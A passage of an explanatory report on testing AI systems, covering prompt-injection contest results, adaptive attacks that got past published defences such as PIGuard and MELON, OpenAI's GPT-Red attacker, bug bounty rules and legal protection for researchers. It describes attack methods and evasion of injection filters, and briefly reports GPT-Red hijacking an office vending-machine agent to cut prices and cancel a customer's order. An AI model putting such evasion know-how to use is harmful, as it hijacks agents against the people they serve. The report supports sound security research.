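Participants averaged 585 attempts each, but the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity, which works out at nearly 4,800 attempts each. The other 414 averaged about 79. Participants could also choose their models and scenarios, so some models and techniques received more attention than others.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences between models are still real. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates. But the number of attackers is a weak check when a few skilled people have so much influence. If two of the best attackers happened to focus on one model, its attack success rate could rise with little change in its number of attackers.

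The uneven effort also makes the published margins of error too small. For example, the success rate for agents that use tools was 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow appears to be calculated as if every attempt were independent. At the contest-wide average of 585 attempts per person, a correlation of only 0.01 between one person's results would make such an interval about 2.6 times as wide. Because effort was concentrated in 50 people, it would be wider still.

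A gap as large as the one between 0.5% and 8.5% would probably remain after these corrections, but smaller gaps, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), are less likely to.

Anthropic also had a possible conflict of interest, because it proposed the competition and its models did best. The random names and automated checks make favouritism unlikely, and researchers from OpenAI, Meta and two government institutes helped write the paper. Still, a company that helps design a test may have trained its models on similar problems.

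### An upper bound, with exceptions

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. Unlike a real attacker, participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would first have to find out, for example, which email to target. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off the filters that some of them normally place around their models, and it disabled step-by-step reasoning in 10 of the 13 models.

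These conditions do favour the attacker, but the success rate is an average over all attempts, including beginners'. Someone who copies the best techniques should do better. Gray Swan reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model. Of these, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, five times the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest. The rules also didn't allow attacks that unfold over several turns. The contest figures are therefore an upper bound only for an average participant under these rules. The paper warns against treating them as measures of security in real use.

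The rerun also showed that successful attacks on strong models are more valuable than successful attacks on weak ones. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in the earlier challenge. The developer of a strong model may therefore learn very little from a contest that produces thousands of successes against weak ones.

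The ranking also changed somewhat. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but fewer of the selected attacks worked on it than on Qwen3 VL. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, but nobody had adapted them to the newer model, so the drop may overstate the improvement.

### The relaunched Arena

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a competition called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. By August 2025, Gray Swan had paid out just over $300,000 across all its competitions.

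Matt Fredrikson, who co-founded and runs the company, told Kahn that attackers' work had become much harder. In the first contest, participants often broke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually break them within about a day. Developers have since made their models substantially more robust. The targets have also changed, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

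Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's online chat community has about 15,000 members. That number has not fallen, but he believes it would have without the company's efforts to keep people interested. The new Arena offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing.

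If he is right, a contest in which the attackers fail is weaker evidence of safety in 2026 than it would have been in 2024, because fewer of the entrants could have succeeded. Fredrikson also sells security testing, so he benefits if companies believe that skilled attackers are scarce. The injection competition had less than a quarter as many participants as the 2025 challenge, which fits his account but doesn't establish it, because the prize money was also less than a quarter as large.

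Gray Swan does not appear to have published results from the October competition yet. Fredrikson said that the public Arena uses "guardrailed" versions of models, whereas the earlier injection competition ran without filters. If the companies' filters were on in the October competition, its success rates will not be comparable with the older ones.

### Fixed tests, automated attacks and people

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks, which is cheaper than a competition and easier to repeat. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much such tests miss. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to the target. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

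In an adaptive attack, the attacker repeatedly tries inputs, scores the system's responses and modifies the most promising inputs for the next round. To test agents, the researchers mainly used an automated search in which a language model suggested the changes, with up to 800 queries to the target per scenario. For other defences, they trained a language model to attack or used a mathematical method that requires access to the target's internals.

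Fixed tests had made many of the defences look far stronger than they were. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show the difference:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks the agent completed | Success rate of fixed attack | Success rate of automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Marking text to show what the agent should trust | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted material | 73% | 21% | 95% |
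| Filter from Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard, another filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, which compares two runs of the agent | 58% | 0% | 89% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but the search got past both most of the time. PIGuard reduced the search's success rate from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half.

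For the human attacks, HackAPrompt's organisers ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 participants and 40 challenges. As in the Arena, participants didn't know which models they were attacking, and they weren't told that some challenges included defences. Shorter attacks earned more points, and the shortest one for each challenge won $200, which gave people a reason to keep refining an attack after it had worked.

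Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, up to 500 people attempted each scenario, and the researchers ran the search only once. They think repeated runs would have improved its results considerably.

A fairer comparison uses the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. On these numbers, an automated attack was roughly as good as a dedicated person in 2025, and the crowd's advantage came largely from its size and variety. This comparison is still imperfect, because people spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios, and the search could see some filters' confidence scores.

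The crowd's perfect record also doesn't show how rarely each attempt worked. With the MELON defence, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11.1% without it. Participants still broke the defence, but it would have been a serious obstacle to an attacker with only a few chances.

For other defences, attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. With the text-marking method, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The defence probably didn't help the attackers. Different people may have tried the challenges with and without it, or participants may have learned from one and applied it to the other. Success rates from an open competition are poor evidence of how well a defence works unless the organiser controls who attacks what.

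Nasr and colleagues recommend testing defences with both automated attacks and human attackers. They consider surviving an automated attack necessary but not sufficient for a claim of robustness. They also say human testers should know about every defence in the system, though their own participants did not. A competition that hides its defences is therefore an easier test for the defender than the one they recommend.

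### A machine that outperformed people

By July 2026 OpenAI had trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections. It learned by playing against other models, which improved their defences at the same time. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), this training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of this kind.

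OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of the Arena's injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The year before, human attackers had outperformed automated attacks.

The 13% is hard to interpret, however. Gray Swan's collection of selected attacks contains 109 that worked on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario, so Arena participants must have broken the model in at least 13 scenarios, more than a third of the 37 in the main contest. Either OpenAI used unusually hard scenarios or it measured something other than whether anyone in the crowd succeeded. If the figure describes a typical person, the result shows that GPT-Red beats an individual, but not that it beats several hundred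 people working on the same problem.

GPT-5.1 was also in the contest only for the second week, so people had less time to attack it. And OpenAI tested its own attacker against its own model. Still, the gap is so large that automated attacks have probably improved a great deal since 2025. In a separate test, GPT-Red attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It lowered prices and cancelled another customer's order.

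Better automated attacks could change the purpose of competitions. A company that can run a strong automated attacker every day has less need for a crowd to produce thousands of routine successful attacks. It would still want people to find techniques its own system has missed, which favours a few experts over a large crowd. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders who want to test its models still depend on competitions or weaker tools.

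### Who gets the attacks

Sponsors get a lot of testing for their money. In the injection competition, the prizes Gray Swan offered came to less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the contest. Participants earn much less than the headline prizes suggest. One participant, a security engineer at a games company, earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year, or less than $10 per challenge, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

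The attacks may be worth more than the rankings. After the injection competition, each partner company received the attacks on its own models and on open ones. The British and American government institutes received everything. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model, along with the software for running the scenarios. Outsiders can therefore repeat the test with their own attacks, but they can't check most of the 8,648 successes. Gray Swan offers to run the full set of selected attacks on request.

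Gray Swan also benefits from the Arena, using its data to train two products, an automated attacker called Shade and a filter called Cygnal, Forbes reports. Investors recently put $40 million into the company. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it also compares in public. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In December 2026 the company launched a public tracker that compares models' safety and draws partly on insights from the Arena (Gray Swan, 2026). The company says that it pays for these public evaluations itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. These safeguards are useful, but readers still have to trust a firm that earns money from the companies it rates.

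Microsoft took a more open approach with LLMail-Inject, a contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Participants tried to get injected instructions past specific defences. One aim was to improve those defences, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues released the attacks as a public dataset in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). Any researcher can use the dataset to build or check a defence, but attackers can use it too. Gray Swan's restrictions make more sense for attacks that still work on widely used products than for those that developers have already blocked.

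Companies also use the results to compare their products. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a test that used 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark. Claude Opus 5 had a 0.2% chance of falling for one attempt and a 2.0% chance over 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% over 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used a fixed set of attacks, a method that Nasr and colleagues found misleading. A developer that has received attacks from earlier contests may also have trained its models to resist similar ones.

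More attacks don't necessarily make better training material. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model separately on two collections of successful attacks, 7,132 from one automated tool and 4,282 from another. Up to 19 of 40 new attacks succeeded against the model trained on the larger collection, compared with up to 11 against the other. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four versions of the experiment, probably in part because many of its attacks were rewordings of the same few tricks.

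This evidence comes from small samples and automated attackers, but Arena participants also reused successful techniques. A contest that pays people according to how many of their attacks succeed gives them a reason to do so. The same researchers got better results when they gave an automated attacker an extra reward for each technique it had not used before. Organisers could offer people a similar bonus, but someone would have to decide when two attacks count as different.

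## Permanent bounty programmes at AI companies

Unlike a competition, which ends after a few weeks, a permanent bounty programme has no end date. The company keeps changing its products while people attack them, and its staff have to deal with whatever reports arrive. OpenAI started its programme for software flaws on 11 April 2023 through the Bugcrowd platform, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* that hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours. By March 2026 OpenAI had rewarded 409 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

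### One report from submission to publication

In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes what happened to a report he sent to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, claiming that ChatGPT had leaked other users' health and personal data. This is his own account, but Bugcrowd's listing confirms the rating, the reward and the outcome.

People who submit a report can't attach conditions to it. OpenAI denies safe harbour to anyone who uses extortion or threats to get a response.

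Submitted reports go through *triage*, in which reviewers decide whether each one is in scope and worth investigating. Reviewers closed Uzonyi's report and later reopened it, and he calls the episode a triage failure. OpenAI may also move a report between its security programme and its newer safety programme at this stage.

The company then tries to reproduce the flaw. That was difficult here because a language model can invent personal data, such as medical records, that looks much like leaked data. Uzonyi calls this the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem". He and OpenAI did not settle whether the data was real.

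A researcher who goes by the name requilence (2025) had run into the same problem a year earlier. On 29 May 2025 the researcher reported to OpenAI what looked like a leak of another user's data, received only an automatic reply, and published a warning on 15 July. OpenAI then explained that a technical fault had sent the model an empty input, and the model had made up a response. Most of the financial figures in the text were round, and they matched no public filings, which suggested that the text was invented. But only OpenAI could search its records for the supposed source conversation, so a prompt human reply might have prevented the false alarm.

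Once reviewers accept a flaw, they rate its severity. Bugcrowd's scale runs from P1, the most serious, to P5, and OpenAI can lower a rating it considers too high. The highest rating does not guarantee the highest payment. Uzonyi's report received a P1 and earned him $2,000, while OpenAI's ordinary rewards went as high as $6,500 in 2024. The firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let it read private chats, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*.

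Bugcrowd lists the flaw Uzonyi reported as accepted and fixed. The listing and the payment suggest that OpenAI found the flaw to be real, but they don't show that the data belonged to real people.

In its policy on reported flaws, OpenAI promises to keep each report confidential until it has a fix, and then to agree a timetable for disclosure with the researcher. Uzonyi published his account with a notice that OpenAI had not approved it and was still analysing the case after the fix. The wait for approval can therefore continue after the company has marked a flaw as resolved. On a discussion forum, requilence said the bounty's permanent non-disclosure terms were the reason for avoiding it and writing to OpenAI directly. Another commenter replied that such terms are fairly standard.

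### What the programmes pay for

OpenAI's security programme covers ordinary software flaws, such as those that let someone use features or see data without permission. In March 2026 the company added the Safety Bug Bounty for abuse that doesn't depend on such flaws. One of the bounty's three categories, on agents, covers prompt injection and OpenAI agents that perform forbidden actions on the company's website at scale. OpenAI also considers reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the researcher can show that material harm is plausible.

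The other two categories are more about protecting the company. They include model answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to evade a ban or manipulate the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account.

ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that participants may use only test accounts and that a problem has to occur consistently, which for hijacked agents means at least half of the time. A reviewer who makes ten attempts can measure that rate only roughly. A reviewer who requires five successes in ten would wrongly reject an attack that truly works 50% of the time in about 38% of checks, and one that works 70% of the time in about 5%.

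The threshold also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. If an attacker plants instructions on a web page that a thousand agents read, a 30% success rate means 300 hijacked agents. OpenAI would not have to pay for a report of that attack.

Anthropic's permanent programme for model safety, which runs through HackerOne, is much narrower and pays for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Participants get free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced product and can submit reports at any time. The reward depends on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Anthropic occasionally adds a round on unreleased classifiers.

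| | OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | The public | The public | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts |
| What earns a reward | Software flaws, such as access to another person's account | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats |
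| Main exclusions | Model safety problems; flaws in some third-party software | Jailbreaks, with rare exceptions | Narrow jailbreaks; software flaws |
| Top reward | About $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 at launch | $35,000 |

Quinn gives the $7,500 figure and compares it with the security programme's maximum of $100,000 at the time. In its public programmes, OpenAI was therefore offering over 13 times as much for the worst software flaw as for the worst safety flaw.

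The two companies also differ on what researchers may say afterwards. In its policy for security reports, OpenAI anticipates eventual publication. Anthropic forbids participants in its safety programme to disclose any jailbreak without its consent, even one it has already fixed.

### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

OpenAI says on its Bugcrowd page that model safety problems do not fit a bounty because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Dealing with them often takes substantial research. The Safety Bug Bounty follows the same logic and pays for problems that a company can fix with clear steps, not for suggestions that would generally improve a model.

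A company normally pays one bounty per flaw and then fixes the flaw. With jailbreaks, it might pay for a hundred rewordings of one trick and still have the underlying weakness. Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition produced 8,648 successful attacks. Paying $200 for each, the lowest reward in OpenAI's original programme, would have cost about $1.7 million.

One objection to these rules is that they leave some of the most important failures unpaid. Someone who finds a way into one customer's account can earn thousands of dollars, while someone who gets a model to help with a serious crime may earn nothing. The response to Google's higher rewards suggests that money affects what people look for. If jailbreaks pay nothing, some of the people best able to find them will presumably work on something else.

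OpenAI's own practice weakens its explanation. Prompt injections often have no discrete fix either, yet OpenAI pays for them through its Safety Bug Bounty. It also pays $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak in its private programme. Both have a clear test of success, either a 50% success rate or a fixed set of questions. A company could write similar tests for other serious harms, such as help with cyberattacks. It would have to prepare the questions, vet the participants and check the answers, as OpenAI already does for biology.

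The exclusion is easier to defend for minor jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are prompts that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. The company may make an exception if a flaw leads directly to user harm, but it also requires specific steps that would fix the problem, so the exception doesn't help much with jailbreaks that have no such fix.

### Machine-written reports

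AI has made it very easy to write a bug report that looks convincing. Curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, many of them AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

The way bounties pay causes this problem, because a researcher whose report is wrong usually loses only the time spent writing it. That loss used to be enough to discourage careless claims. Suppose a project pays $500 per flaw and an AI tool can write a report for $1. Sending a report is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.2% chance of being right. If 1% of such reports are right, the senders make an average profit of $4 on each. The project has to check an average of 100 reports to find one flaw, which takes 100 hours at an hour each.

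Raising the reward encourages more baseless reports. At $5,000, a report with only a 0.02% chance of being right becomes worth sending. A deposit that senders lose if their report proves baseless would discourage such reports, but it would also put off honest beginners, who make more mistakes.

A large AI company can check more reports than a small open-source project can. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's engineers use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and to test fixes. If models can do most of the checking, receiving many bad reports is less of a problem. People would still need to check reports like Uzonyi's, because reproducing the output does not show whose data it was.

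### The break-in at OpenAI

AI also helps people find real flaws. In the summer of 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they used Claude Opus 5, a rival's model, to combine a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a weakness in OpenAI's login system. This let them take over several employees' accounts and reach an internal code repository. They proposed a harmless code change to prove they had access, reported the flaws and stopped.

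The model seems to have made a large difference. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says the older Claude Opus 4.8 had struggled over several sessions to produce a working attack. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, and Hacktron's *Medien*, a list of the firm's media coverage, dates the break-in to the following day. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that the work took under three days and that one of the researchers estimated it would have taken two to three months without AI.

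That estimate comes from a firm that sells security research, and nobody checked it by repeating the work without AI. The researchers were experts using a special version of Claude that Anthropic gives to qualified security practitioners, so their success doesn't show that a beginner with an ordinary subscription could have done the same. But the AI cost less than $3,000 for the team's wider two-month project, which also found flaws affecting Slack, Zoom and Meta.

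OpenAI's bounty covered the weakness in its login system, but not the attack on the forum that the researchers used to reach it. OpenAI said its award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", the maker of the forum software. India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that flaws in that software were outside the programme's scope. NDTV Profit, however, describes the break-in as part of OpenAI's bug bounty programme. The payment doesn't show whether OpenAI approved of the researchers going into employees' accounts.

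A researcher who had kept strictly to the scope, which real intruders have no reason to do, would probably have missed how the two flaws worked together or been unable to prove it.

Hacktron says OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the report. OpenAI restricted what the forum's login tokens could do and ended the affected sessions. It paid the team $6,500 on 1 September and later thanked the researchers publicly.

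OpenAI then hired Hacktron. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Zhang, who runs the firm, announced that its researchers would work with OpenAI's engineers and give priority to connections with third-party services. Zhang presents this as a continuation of the firm's bounty work. OpenAI is using the contract to examine a kind of connection that its bounty had only partly covered. The contract and the publicity were probably worth more to Hacktron than the $6,500 award, so the size of the award is a poor guide to why the firm did the work.

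### Larger rewards and a security sprint

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards. It had already lifted the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, as reported by Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. The new maximum of about $172,000 keeps the same base of $100,000 for exceptional findings and multiplies it by three bonuses. A flaw in a recently launched feature earns 30% more, a high-quality report 15% more, and the top tier of a loyalty scheme, by implication, another 15%:

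$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

This is OpenAI's example of what someone could earn, and the company has not said it has paid anyone that much. The change in ordinary rewards matters more. OpenAI now pays a base of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its main products. In another of its examples, the reward for a flaw that allows one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which also includes all three bonuses. A newcomer who sends an excellent report about an older feature would get $34,500, if the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing.

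OpenAI also promised to top up any reward from the previous 30 days that would have been higher under the new rates. Hacktron had received its reward two months earlier, so it did not qualify.

OpenAI pays the 15% quality bonus to people who supply a demonstration it can reproduce, which should help its engineers. Clubic notes that OpenAI doesn't present the change as a response to machine-written reports. The bonus is unlikely to discourage those reports, because people who send hundreds of weak ones lose nothing by missing it.

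The loyalty scheme favours experienced participants, although a bounty also needs newcomers to find what those participants have missed. But someone who has studied OpenAI's systems for years may be better at finding complicated flaws like the one Hacktron used.

Alongside the higher rewards, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral Systems would join its next internal security sprint, a short period when staff focus on finding and fixing flaws. The researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses and test the company's defences. OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to the previous sprint, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*. OpenAI said it was doing more because "traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient", a quotation TechRadar used as its article's title. The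 sprint may leave fewer flaws for bounty hunters to find, even as the higher rewards attract more hunters.

### What 409 rewarded flaws can't show

The number of rewarded reports is the most convenient statistic about a permanent programme, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, nearly two years after its programme started. It rewarded another 200 in the following year, so the monthly average rose from about 9 to about 17.

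Several changes could have increased the count without making OpenAI's existing products any less secure. The company had just multiplied its top reward by five and added temporary bonuses. It was also releasing new products, which gave people more to attack, and researchers were getting better AI tools.

The number of rewards a bounty programme pays depends on how many flaws are in scope and on the chance that someone finds each one, reports it and gets paid. A product with 1,000 flaws, each with a 10% chance of leading to a reward in a given year, will produce about 100 rewards. So will a product with 200 flaws and a 50% chance for each. At the end of the year, the first has about 900 flaws left and the second has about 100, but their published reward counts would be the same.

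Changes in scope also affect the total. When OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty, it began paying for problems that had previously earned nothing, so a rise in its combined total would partly reflect the new rules. The total still excludes any jailbreak that falls outside both programmes, however dangerous.

The total also counts every flaw equally, whether it earned $200 or $100,000. Hacktron found a route into OpenAI's internal code that involved two flaws but received an award for only one, so the finding would add no more to the total than a minor bug.

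To interpret the count, readers would need to know how many people were looking, how long they spent and how serious their findings were. Public databases of software flaws contain little of this information. OpenAI generally assigns catalogue numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to those on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs.

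## Rules and legal protection for outside testers

The terms of a bounty protect the people who take part in it. Many others, such as academics studying how often a chatbot gives racist answers, test AI products without joining a programme. They use ordinary accounts, whose terms of service often forbid the prompts they need to send.

### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024, 23 authors with backgrounds in AI, security and law proposed legal protection for outside testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. All except Cohere prohibited jailbreaks and similar attacks in their terms of service. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if the researcher disclosed the results properly, but it did not explicitly promise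 legal protection.

A developer could close a researcher's account or even sue for breaking these terms. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their rules. The group found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

There is less evidence on actual bans. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how many bans there were or what led to them. The case they describe is that of the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, who had published evidence that Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Such suspensions can cost a researcher hundreds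 of dollars in lost fees, and opening a new account is difficult because the company also blocks credit cards and email addresses.

The group also drew on informal discussions with colleagues. Some researchers chose less sensitive subjects because they were unsure how companies would react. Others shared their findings only with close contacts, and many had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research. Leaving out those who gave up would understate the problem, but people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, which would overstate it. The discussions show that some researchers had these fears, but not how common the fears were. OpenAI, for example, often enforced its rules loosely.

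The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. A company offering the *legal safe harbour* would promise not to sue people who test in good faith. It would treat their research as authorised under anti-hacking law, waive any terms of service that forbid it, and make it known that they had acted in good faith if someone else sued them. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta's and Anthropic's policies for security research gave the companies "final and sole discretion" over that question.

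The *technical safe harbour* would protect researchers' accounts. A company could let a university or other independent body vet researchers in advance, give them access through its own account and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as such an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

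One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that criminals would gain nothing from the claim, because the protection depends on how people behave, which a court can examine afterwards. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company that sees a stream of questions about dangerous biology may have to decide at once whether to cut the user off. Vetting researchers in advance would solve this, but it would also exclude some of the people the proposal is meant to help.

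More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter released with the paper. According to the announcement, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, bans keep honest researchers away from weaknesses that malicious users go on exploiting.

### What companies and platforms have changed

Before the paper came out, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. A February 2025 Stanford HAI brief by some of the same authors repeated that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. The brief relied on the 2024 review, so it doesn't show whether the companies had improved since then.

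In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can add to their programmes (HackerOne, 2026). It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and tests of unintended outputs. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if third parties bring claims over authorised work.

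HackerOne's help page *Safe Harbor* recommends terms close to those proposed in 2024. Protection should apply from the start of the research, even if the researcher accepts the programme's rules only when submitting a report. The company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it should not withdraw protection afterwards.

But the AI statement has weaknesses. HackerOne applies its older statement for security research to new programmes by default, while companies have to opt in to the AI one. Adopting it doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could display the AI research badge and still exclude jailbreaks. HackerOne's description of the protection also mentions legal action but not account bans, so the technical half of the 2024 proposal still depends on each developer.

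CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI vets members of its red-teaming network and decides who works on what. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic defines good-faith research in its disclosure policy as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. That definition suits a bounty hunter better than an academic who mainly wants to publish a comparison of several models.

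### Good-faith testing under US law

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The policy guides prosecutors but does not change the law. Researchers could still face civil liability, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022).

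It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers. Getting a model to reveal another customer's data exposes a security flaw, but measuring racial bias in its answers may not. In *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), HackerOne asked the department to protect AI testing too. Nearly two years later, its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the existing policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Without further guidance, she said, companies should offer protection themselves.

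Researchers also sought an exemption under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law behind the threat to Felten's team in 2001, prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Security researchers already had an exemption, and in the 2024 round AI researchers asked for one covering tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

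One issue in the request was whether the law was deterring anyone. In a letter supporting the exemption, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) cited the open letter with 350 signatures. The council also argued that the Copyright Office had never required lawsuits or legal threats as proof of harm. Opponents replied that the exemption was premature and so broad that it could cover Blu-ray players. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these requests, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 did not apply to most of the proposed research, but that some prompts might violate it. The Justice Department also showed some support, according to Law360's *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says*.

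The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed (Federal Register, 2024). The Register accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from copyright law would not help. For example, it could not restore an account that a company had closed. This finding is consistent with what Longpre and colleagues had reported. The Librarian urged Congress to take up the issue.

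Alger (2024) reported in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* that the Office had declared common AI research techniques lawful under section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that some research is still at risk. For example, section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security. The exemptions granted in 2024 last three years, so researchers can expect another chance to request one in 2027.

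| Protection | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal charges over good-faith security research | Private lawsuits; AI research that isn't about security |
| Copyright Office statement, 2024 | Claims under section 1201 over common AI research techniques | Other techniques; anti-hacking law; account bans |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour, 2026 | Lawsuits by companies that adopt it | Companies that don't adopt it; systems outside a programme's scope |
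| Technical safe harbour, proposed in 2024 | Account bans | Depends on each developer |

No company can promise immunity from criminal charges. This matters most for tests of image generators, because producing some kinds of images is a crime whatever the tester's purpose. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, protect the testers.

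### Europe and the UK

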